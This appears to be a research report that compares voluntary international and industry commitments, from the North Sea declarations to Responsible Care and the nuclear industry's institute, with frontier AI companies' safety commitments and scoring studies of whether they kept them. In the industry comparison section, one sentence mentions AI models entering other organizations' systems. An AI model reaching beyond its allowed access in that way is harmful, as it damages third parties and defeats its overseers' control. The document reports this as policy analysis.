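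In London in 1987, the ministers promised to cut the nitrogen and phosphorus reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. These nutrients feed algae, which can use up the oxygen that other marine life needs. The ministers set a similar target for dangerous substances carried by rivers, and agreed to stop dumping harmful industrial waste and to phase out the burning of waste on ships. At The Hague in 1990, they listed 36 substances to cut by at least half and set a target of a 70 percent reduction for mercury, cadmium, lead and dioxins. Governments reported on their progress at later conferences.

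*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) compared the North Sea declarations with the binding conventions, along with similar pairs of agreements on air pollution and fishing subsidies. It found that governments accepted ambitious goals more easily when the agreement was not binding. The main reason was that non-binding agreements were more flexible, rather than that governments could avoid ratification at home or disregard the cost of compliance. The North Sea conferences could bring together the states around that sea, while the conventions also included countries such as Spain and Portugal, which had less interest in it.

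Ambitious declarations also pressure reluctant governments in negotiations over binding rules. After the 1987 conference, the commission that administered the Oslo Convention adopted binding decisions to end the dumping of industrial waste and the burning of waste at sea. Burning stopped in 1991, more than three years before the ministers' original deadline. Skjærseth and colleagues warn that such pressure depends on public attention and on reasonable agreement about the risks and possible solutions.

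Skjærseth and colleagues still found that binding agreements were usually better at changing behavior. Governments prepare and negotiate these agreements more thoroughly, so they are more likely to carry out any targets that survive the negotiations. Binding agreements also tended to have stronger verification and review, but governments can add these to non-binding agreements too.

By 1995 most of the states had cut phosphorus pollution by roughly half, but their nitrogen cuts fell well short of that. Much of the phosphorus came from sewage and detergents, which governments could address by upgrading treatment plants and changing product rules. Most of the nitrogen came from farms, where cuts required changes by many thousands of farmers and often met strong political resistance. The same ministers had made both promises in the same document, so the document's legal status cannot explain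 the difference.

Binding EU laws may explain some of the success in the North Sea. In 1991 the EU adopted one directive on sewage treatment and another on nitrates from farming. When agreements overlap, researchers could easily credit the wrong one. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares an EU directive on air pollution with a UN protocol that had much weaker enforcement. The protocol seemed to reduce emissions, but a statistical comparison attributed the reductions to the directive. In the North Sea, however, the declarations came first and helped create support for binding rules, so they may deserve some of the credit for what those rules achieved.

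### Climate targets under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 applies a form of pledge and review to greenhouse gas emissions, whose damage falls mostly on other countries. It is a treaty, but it doesn't legally oblige countries to meet the targets they set. Countries must submit new targets every five years and report their emissions, and experts review the reports. Governments also assess their collective progress every five years, next in 2028, but they don't assess individual countries.

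Many governments have been slow even to make their pledges. According to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*, only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced targets for 2035 by the September 30, 2025 deadline. About two thirds of countries had submitted new targets by October 2026.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' policies and pledges with the agreement's goals every year. The next table shows its latest projections, from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

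| Scenario | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Current policies continue | 2.8°C |
| Countries fully keep their pledges and make similar efforts afterwards | 2.6°C |
| Countries also meet their net-zero targets | about 2.1°C |
| Goal of the agreement | well below 2°C, while pursuing 1.5°C |

The pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. UNEP no longer considers it possible to avoid passing 1.5°C by a significant margin. To limit peak warming to between 1.7 and 1.8°C and have about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions by 45 percent over the same period. In UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the gap between this path and the most generous reading of the pledges is 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2035, compared with total global emissions of 58.4 billion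 tonnes in 2025.

Most of the shortfall in limiting climate change comes from weak pledges rather than broken ones. If every country kept its pledge, projected warming would fall by only 0.2°C and would still be well above 2°C. This fits the argument that parties commit to little when there is no strong enforcement.

Projected warming has nevertheless fallen from the 3 to 3.5°C estimated when governments adopted the agreement, according to UNEP text in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Emissions have also grown more slowly, by an average of 0.8 percent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 percent from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reported that UNEP believes the agreement played a key role in lowering the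 projections.

Cheaper technology is the main rival explanation. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, and countries now build them partly because they save money. Government support helped lower their cost, but much of that support began before 2015. The pandemic also temporarily reduced emissions in the later period. UNEP cites evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but this doesn't show how many of those policies governments would have adopted without the Paris Agreement.

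Small changes in the projections from one year to the next are poor evidence either way. In 2025 UNEP estimated that fully implementing the pledges would limit warming to 2.3–2.5°C, down from 2.6–2.8°C the year before. But PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* attributes 0.1°C of the difference to changes in method. In 2026 the estimate rose to 2.6°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the report, attributed the worse outlook to the American withdrawal from the agreement and to higher estimates of past emissions.

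The American withdrawal also made compliance look better. The gap between policies and pledges appeared to narrow in 2026 mainly because UNEP had stopped counting the American pledge and used current American policies instead. A measure of compliance that covers only the remaining promises may improve when a reluctant party leaves, because that party's shortfall is no longer counted. Meanwhile, American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

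### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield. Each side's weapons gave the other a reason to keep its own. After a failed coup in Moscow that August, the Soviet government was also at risk of losing control of weapons in republics that were about to become independent.

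On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an agreement. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps on October 5, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, confirmed and extended them in January 1992. The two sides signed no treaty on these weapons and arranged no inspections. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which they had signed in July 1991, took nine years to negotiate.

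The United States had brought the weapons home by July 1992 and dismantled its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. The tactical weapons in the other Soviet republics had all reached Russia by May 1992, which prevented several new states from inheriting them.

Much less is known about what Russia did with the weapons afterwards. It reported in 2000 that it had almost finished destroying its nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, but no outsider could check this. Western estimates of the original Soviet stockpile differed by thousands of warheads, so even an accurate count of what remained would not have shown how many Russia had destroyed. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not fully kept its commitments. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the steps had been gestures of goodwill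 rather than obligations.

Both governments also had reasons to withdraw the weapons regardless of what the other did. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, had dissolved in July 1991, so American artillery shells in Germany no longer had a plausible target. Soviet leaders wanted to secure their own weapons before the country broke up. The withdrawals may therefore have required little sacrifice. But the American announcement probably affected the timing, because Gorbachev answered within eight days and could present the withdrawal to his generals as mutual.

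The withdrawals were fast because they were informal, but this also made them easy to reverse. In 2023 Russia announced that it had begun to station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, more than 30 years after the last Soviet ones had left.

### What the stronger cases had in common

The most successful promises were to match foreign bank rules, stop dumping and burning waste in the North Sea, reduce phosphorus pollution and withdraw tactical nuclear weapons. The government or authority that made each promise could largely carry it out itself. For example, a bank supervisor can set a capital requirement, and a president can order weapons off a ship. Reforming pensions and cutting nitrogen pollution and national emissions depend much more on people and companies that had made no promise, including coalition partners, farmers and voters.

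These promises also specified actions or amounts, so it was clear what would count as keeping them. That was not enough, since the nitrogen target was as precise as the phosphorus target but was not met. The number of parties that mattered was also small. Two governments controlled the nuclear weapons, eight countries bordered the North Sea or its approaches, and only 14 countries matched any of the bank rules in the latest assessment.

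Formal review does not distinguish the stronger cases from the weaker ones. The open method of coordination and the Paris Agreement both have elaborate review procedures, while the nuclear withdrawals had none. The first withdrawals went ahead without inspection, but without it the United States could not establish whether Russia had kept the rest of its promises. Review seems more useful for checking whether parties have kept their commitments than for motivating them to do so.

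In the stronger cases, the parties mostly promised to do things that required little of them or that they already had reasons to do. Their success is therefore weak evidence that non-binding promises can sustain large sacrifices. Frontier AI developers resemble those parties in that they are few and each can decide for itself when to release a model or how to isolate a test. But a long delay in releasing a model could cost a developer much more, relative to its size, than matching Norway's capital rules cost Sweden's banks.

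## Statistical studies of industry self-regulation

It is hard to tell what the agreements between governments achieved, partly because few comparable governments stayed out of them. Industry programs are easier to evaluate because many companies never join. U.S. law also requires many factories to report their toxic emissions, so researchers don't have to rely on what members choose to disclose.

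### The problem of who joins

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary program, and those that join may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their results, a problem called selection bias. Suppose a program has no effect, but the companies that join were already planning to cut their emissions by 20 percent, while the others were planning to cut theirs by 5 percent. In a simple comparison, the program would appear to have cut emissions by an extra 15 percentage points. Conversely, if heavy polluters join to improve their image, a program that helps a little may look harmful.

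One remedy is matching, which compares each member with a non-member of similar size, products and past emissions. It can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much the managers care about safety. Another is difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members after a program begins with the change among non-members over the same period. This removes any constant difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have followed the same trend without the program.

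Researchers can also look for an instrumental variable, something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other effect on the outcome. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining a program may become cheaper or more attractive for the whole company. Dow's Louisiana plant then becomes a member for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Researchers can use such outside reasons for joining to estimate the effect of membership. The method fails if Dow learns something in New Jersey that also helps it cut pollution in Louisiana, because researchers would then wrongly attribute that reduction to the program.

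### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In the late 1980s, the industry's main US trade association responded with a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the chemical industry's Responsible Care program listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A board member of the industry association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress with no required outside check, and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

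King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each factory's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what was normal for a factory of that size making similar products. The companies in Responsible Care, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, were larger and better known than the rest. They also polluted more than similar companies, which fits the suspicion that some joined to deflect criticism.

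From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about 6 percent of a standard deviation in relative emissions per year, and it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for company characteristics that stayed constant. But that test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the comparison with non-members makes the program look worse than it was.

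In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, the published version of their study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used instrumental variables on a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the program. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

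The size of that estimate is somewhat uncertain. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, members' pollution per employee was about 20 percent above that of similar plants in a regression without instrumental variables. With instrumental variables, the gap shrank to between 3 and 5 percent and was not statistically significant. Most of the apparent harm was due to which companies joined. But neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average, and in the earlier one the largest reduction within the margin of error was only 2 percent.

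Responsible Care did better at reducing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 percent. Using matching, they estimated that it prevented only 0.66 per 100 plants, less than a quarter as many.

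One possible reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Companies may have been more willing to learn from one another how to prevent accidents than to spend money on reducing pollution. If the same holds for AI, a voluntary program would do more to prevent theft of developers' model weights than to reduce risks that fall mostly on others.

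### What outside audits changed

Critics had long blamed the program's results on the lack of independent checks. The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview* still presents the certification audits as proof that members do what the program requires.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with non-members before and after the change. They found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, ran a similar test on 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

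These results don't show that audits are useless in general. The auditors check whether a company has a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, and a company can have such a system while polluting as much as before. An audit of an AI developer could have the same weakness if it checked whether the company had a testing procedure but not whether its models were safe. Accidents are also rare, so even a study with a large sample may not detect a modest improvement.

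*Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that member companies also benefited from fewer planned visits by government inspectors, and possibly more lenient ones. When a program does little to reduce pollution, this creates a risk that the authorities will relax their scrutiny of companies that have not improved.

The Responsible Care program also seems to have protected companies from one another's accidents. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. The company responsible for an accident lost an average of about 1 percent of its expected market value within five days. Other companies' losses grew after Bhopal, then shrank after Responsible Care began, particularly when the accident happened at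 a member's plant.

Investors may have believed that members were becoming safer, and the accident study suggests they were partly right. But Barnett and King point out that an association can also reassure the public through advertising, lobbying and a coordinated message. A company that fears for the industry's reputation has a reason to support either real improvement or better publicity, whichever is cheaper.

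### Toxic chemicals and trends already under way

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its first voluntary program, 33/50, in 1991. It aimed to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, report that about 1,300 companies joined. Participants did not have to set numerical targets and faced no penalty for dropping out. They received publicity, some technical information and certificates of appreciation. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50 percent goal a year early.

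Much of this success had little to do with the program. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007) cites a US General Accounting Office finding that 40 percent of the reductions the EPA counted took place before the program existed and 25 percent came from companies that never joined. These two shares may overlap, so participants' cuts after 1991 made up between 35 and 60 percent of the total. Participants would have made some of those cuts anyway.

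Germany provides an extreme example of the same problem. Brouhle and colleagues describe a pledge by German industry to cut its energy consumption by 20 percent by 2005, or 1.3 percent a year. According to the figures they cite, the industry had already been achieving 2.3 percent a year between 1970 and 1993, so it could have kept its pledge while making slower progress than before.

Khanna and Damon (1999) made the first careful estimate of 33/50's effect in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*. They studied chemical companies, corrected for selection, and found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Participation also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that they were spending substantial sums, though investors expected higher profits in the long run.

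Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disagreed. They studied companies from 19 industry groups and found that the decline between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend. But the two studies covered different industries and years, so the later one doesn't rule out an early effect among chemical companies.

In their 2011 paper, Vidovic and Khanna compared 2,034 factories belonging to 197 companies that had joined the program. Some of these factories had made their own commitments to the EPA and others had not. A factory's own commitment made no detectable difference to its emissions. However, a company that took its promise seriously might have cut emissions at all its factories, and this comparison would miss that. Vidovic and Khanna also note that Bi and Khanna (2009) found a decline when they included factories of companies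 outside the program. These studies support at most a modest effect, far smaller than the headline figure.

### Clear targets and the threat of a law

Weak goals are a common explanation for such results. *Study* (2008), a report in the magazine Environmental Protection, describes how Darnall and Sides reviewed nine earlier studies, found disappointing performance, and suggested that companies outside the programs may have set themselves harder goals.

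But Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence that joining a program with demanding goals reduced emissions among American metal finishers, which coat and polish metal parts. The EPA and several trade associations launched the program in 1998. It asked finishers to halve their water use, cut their releases of organic toxic chemicals by 90 percent and meet five other goals by 2002. Members got free technical help and could compare their results with other members'. About 550 facilities eventually joined.

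In 1995 the EPA proposed strict new limits on the industry's wastewater. Facilities more exposed to this threat of regulation cut their emissions more, whether or not they had joined the program. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a credible threat can reduce emissions even without a voluntary commitment. In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule, though there was no clear evidence that their voluntary program had achieved what the rule would have.

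Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that regulators rewarded companies for joining the 33/50 program by scrutinizing them less. That gives companies a reason to join, but it helps the public only if they then do more than the lost scrutiny would have made them do.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of one another

Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs depend on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and on clear, impartial evaluation of what members do. The American nuclear industry has come closest to this combination.

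In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The companies had learned that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

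The institute inspects each plant every couple of years, using teams that include experienced staff from other operators. It gives each plant a rating, which it keeps from the public but shows to the industry's chief executives when they meet. An executive whose plant does badly therefore has to face the people whose businesses it endangers. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

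The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant, backs the institute. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute has twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one of these cases the commission ordered a shutdown. So a plant that ignores the institute risks a legally binding penalty, even though the institute is a private body.

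Rees concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. US plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979, which is consistent with this conclusion. But there is no good way to measure how much of the improvement the institute caused, because all the operators joined at about the same time, leaving no outsiders to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this problem is common in concentrated industries.

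The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, including those on operator training and emergency planning. Operators were gaining experience and had just seen how much an accident could cost its owner. Even if the institute deserves most of the credit, nobody can say whether peer inspection, embarrassment in front of other executives, insurance or the regulator mattered most, and they may work only in combination.

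### Banks that promised net zero

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was large and prominent, but it had little effect and then collapsed. Banks founded it in 2021 with United Nations support. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for the most polluting industries. At its height, the alliance had more than 140 members, including the largest American banks.

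*Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, tested whether such promises changed anything. It used the European Central Bank's confidential records of loans to companies to follow the same borrower's dealings with different banks. Like the members of Responsible Care, the banks that made commitments were larger than the rest and had more business with polluting industries to begin with.

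Compared with other banks, these banks did not cut their lending to high-emitting companies or charge those companies more. Many of the banks had said they would use their influence to make borrowers cleaner, but a company was no more likely to set a climate target after its bank made a commitment. Joining did improve the banks' scores from agencies that rate environmental and social conduct.

The study covers only the first few years of a promise about 2050, so it doesn't rule out a later effect. But it is strong evidence against an immediate effect, because it uses loan records, which are much more detailed than anything the banks publish about themselves.

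The alliance did not last long enough for a second test. In 2022, Republican attorneys general in 19 US states began investigating six large banks over their membership, and Republicans in Congress argued that such climate alliances might violate antitrust law by coordinating a boycott of fossil fuel companies. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, after Donald Trump's election victory, and the other five had followed by early January 2025, before his inauguration. Canadian and Japanese banks then left too.

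In April 2025 the remaining members dropped the alliance's requirement to align their business with a 1.5°C limit on warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. The alliance ceased operations in October 2025, leaving only voluntary guidance for banks.

Political pressure and legal risk both made membership less attractive, and their effects are hard to separate. Members had little to lose by leaving because the alliance could not penalize them, and each departure made the next one less conspicuous. Antitrust law is also an obstacle to safety talks between AI companies, though an agreement about testing is easier to defend than one about whom to do business with.

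### How closely these industries resemble AI

How relevant these cases are to frontier AI depends on how many companies have to cooperate, whether others can see a company cheating, and whether one company's accident harms the rest.

| Industry | Companies | Visibility of cheating | Harm to the rest from one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | About 1,500, roughly a tenth of them in Responsible Care | High for reported emissions, low for safety practices | Moderate, mostly to reputation |
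| Nuclear power | A few dozen operators | High for the institute's inspectors, low for the public | Severe |
| Banks in the alliance | More than 140 | High only with access to loan records | Small |
| Frontier AI | A handful | High for releases, low for testing and security | Potentially severe |

Nuclear power is the closest match to AI in number of companies and shared danger. A serious AI accident could lead governments to restrict every developer, just as Three Mile Island threatened every nuclear operator. An AI accident could also directly damage other companies, as when Anthropic's models entered other organizations' systems. The banks are a poor match because a bank that lends to a coal company does no special harm to other banks, which may even be glad to take the business.

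The nuclear comparison fails because AI developers compete more directly than nuclear utilities did. American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so a utility that closed a plant for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. Utilities could also let one another's engineers inspect their plants without revealing much of commercial value. An AI developer that pauses may lose customers and its technical lead, and it would be very unlikely to open its research to a competitor's staff. AI inspectors would therefore have to come from an independent body, and a regulator or insurer would have to be willing to act on their findings.

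AI developers' conduct is less visible to outsiders than chemical companies' was. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because US law had required chemical companies to report their emissions since 1987, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. A comparable rule for AI might require every developer to report security breaches and the results of standard safety tests, whether or not it had signed a voluntary commitment.

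Even with such data, a handful of companies is too few for the statistical methods that researchers used on thousands of factories. If all the frontier developers sign the same promise at once, there will also be no non-signatories to compare them with. Researchers could still look within each company, for instance by checking whether the practices it promised to improve changed more than those it had made no promise about. But a company might improve the promised practices by moving staff away from the others, which could then get worse.

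## Whether AI companies did what they promised: the scoring studies

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study, so researchers have compared each company's public record with the text of its promises. They learn more from this about whether companies kept their promises than about whether the promises changed what the companies did.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises:

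- have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave, which is known as red-teaming
- work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders
- reward outsiders for reporting flaws
- help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, for instance through watermarks
- publish reports on models' capabilities, limitations and proper uses
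- prioritize research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

Some of the promises are worded quite precisely. The companies promised to limit access to model weights to people "whose job function requires it", which an auditor inside the company could check. They also promised that their reports on significant new models would include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, which anyone can check. But the same document also commits them to "protecting children" and to helping citizens understand AI, without specifying what they would have to do to keep those promises.

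The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the companies that joined in September, they applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. It had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model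 or system at all" if it couldn't keep risks below those thresholds.

The deadline is precise, but the promise to stop is less strict than it sounds, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can make the promise easier to keep by setting them high. The text puts some conditions on this choice. Companies should take input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and keep the thresholds in line with international agreements that those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risks, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. However, no outsider has to approve the thresholds, and companies can change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

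### How a promise becomes a score

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 White House signatories on their 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. Vague wording in the promises was one of the main reasons for their disagreements, which the whole team settled.

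One indicator comes from the promise to establish a "robust insider threat detection program" for model weights. A company earned the point if it showed that it ran such a program for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its published safety policy indicated that an insider risk program was part of its security standard. Salesforce got zero because, although it sells insider threat detection to its customers, the researchers found no clear sign that it used the service to protect its own AI systems. Amazon also got zero because the researchers found nothing specific to its Nova models.

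This score does not measure whether a program is "robust". A brief mention in a policy document scores as high as a large, well-run program, and an excellent program that the company never mentions scores zero.

### High scores for watermarks, low scores for security

Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13 percent.

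| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and similar tools | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |

The watermark score is somewhat inflated, because half of the companies had no models that produced audio or images and passed by default. The other eight still averaged about 84 percent. Many of them followed an industry standard for labeling content, and six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the body that develops it.

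Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did best, with two out of three points each. In some of the paper's tables, Palantir passes by default because it doesn't develop frontier models. Counting it that way raises the average to 23 percent.

These low scores are hard to interpret. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses, though for each of the three indicators at least one company had published enough to earn the point. The promise also covers only unreleased weights, and Meta and Stability AI publish the weights of their flagship models. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had scored companies' policies against British government guidance and also marked Meta down for how it secured model weights.

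The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier signatories' business practices fit the promises better. The gap was even larger between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for exchanging safety practices. The six members averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37 percent.

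Part of this gap comes from the scoring itself, because forum members earn two of the 30 points for sharing information through the forum. That accounts for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points. The rest could reflect selection, as in the studies of Responsible Care. Companies with large safety and policy teams are probably more likely both to join such a forum and to publish the documents that earn points.

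### Were precise promises kept more often?

The indicator scores allow a rough test. The promises on societal risks and society's greatest challenges are the vaguest because they mostly commit companies to "advancing", "protecting" or "supporting" something. Companies earned about 46 percent of the available points on the seven indicators for these two promises. They earned about 47 percent on the 19 indicators for red-teaming, information sharing, weight security, flaw reporting and public reports. This comparison leaves out watermarks because so many companies passed by default.

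The result depends little on which promises are classed as vague. The companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information, so that promise could count as vague too. If it does, the companies score about 49 percent on the vague promises and about 45 percent on the precise ones.

However, the researchers were lenient with vague promises. They gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the promise. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter reading would have lowered these scores, but the text of the promises gives no basis for choosing one.

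A better comparison is among the seven indicators for the promise to publish reports. They are all fairly specific, and outsiders can check each one by reading what the company published.

| What the company published | Companies, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Effects on society, such as bias | 7 |
| Evaluations of severe safety risks | 5 |
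| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company described what its model could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Nearly all listed prohibited uses, which helps protect a company when a customer misuses its model. Far fewer published test results that could embarrass them or delay a launch. Self-interest therefore seems to explain compliance better than precise wording does. The precise wording was still useful because it let outsiders see that 11 companies had left out their evaluations of severe risks.

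### What public evidence leaves out

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a promise. Of the eight promises, only the one on reports required companies to publish what they had done, so a company could have kept the others without disclosing it. Some zeros may also concern models the promises did not cover. For instance, Wang and colleagues scored Microsoft on Phi-4, a small model well short of the industry's frontier.

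The scores are even weaker evidence of whether the promises changed what companies did. They record what companies had disclosed by a single date, with no comparable measurement from before the promises. A company that had run a bug bounty for years would get the same point as one that started its program because of the White House commitments.

Wang and colleagues don't report any company responses to their scores, but eight of the companies had already published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments. The researchers disagreed with some of these accounts. Meta said it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty program without saying whether the program covered its AI systems. The researchers praised Anthropic for a web page that matches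 each commitment with specific actions, but did not treat the page as proof that the company had kept its commitments.

The study also scores companies one at a time, so it can't show whether the promises led them to align their policies. Its indicators on information sharing come closest to showing this. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, but only seven belonged to a forum that shared sensitive information about risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a standing arrangement to share such information with the government.

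According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced in February 2026 that its members had done so, but didn't say which companies had shared what. Outsiders still can't tell whether one developer's warning has ever changed what another did.

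### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. Four more companies joined the original 16, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early tracker, shows which of the 20 had published a framework.

| Status in METR's early list | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
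| Draft published | xAI |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing published | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

A later count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* put the number of companies with a published policy at 12.

The promise probably led several companies to write down a policy earlier than they otherwise would have. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published frameworks in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. The promise can't explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The dates also don't show whether the companies that published in February 2025 tested their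 models more carefully.

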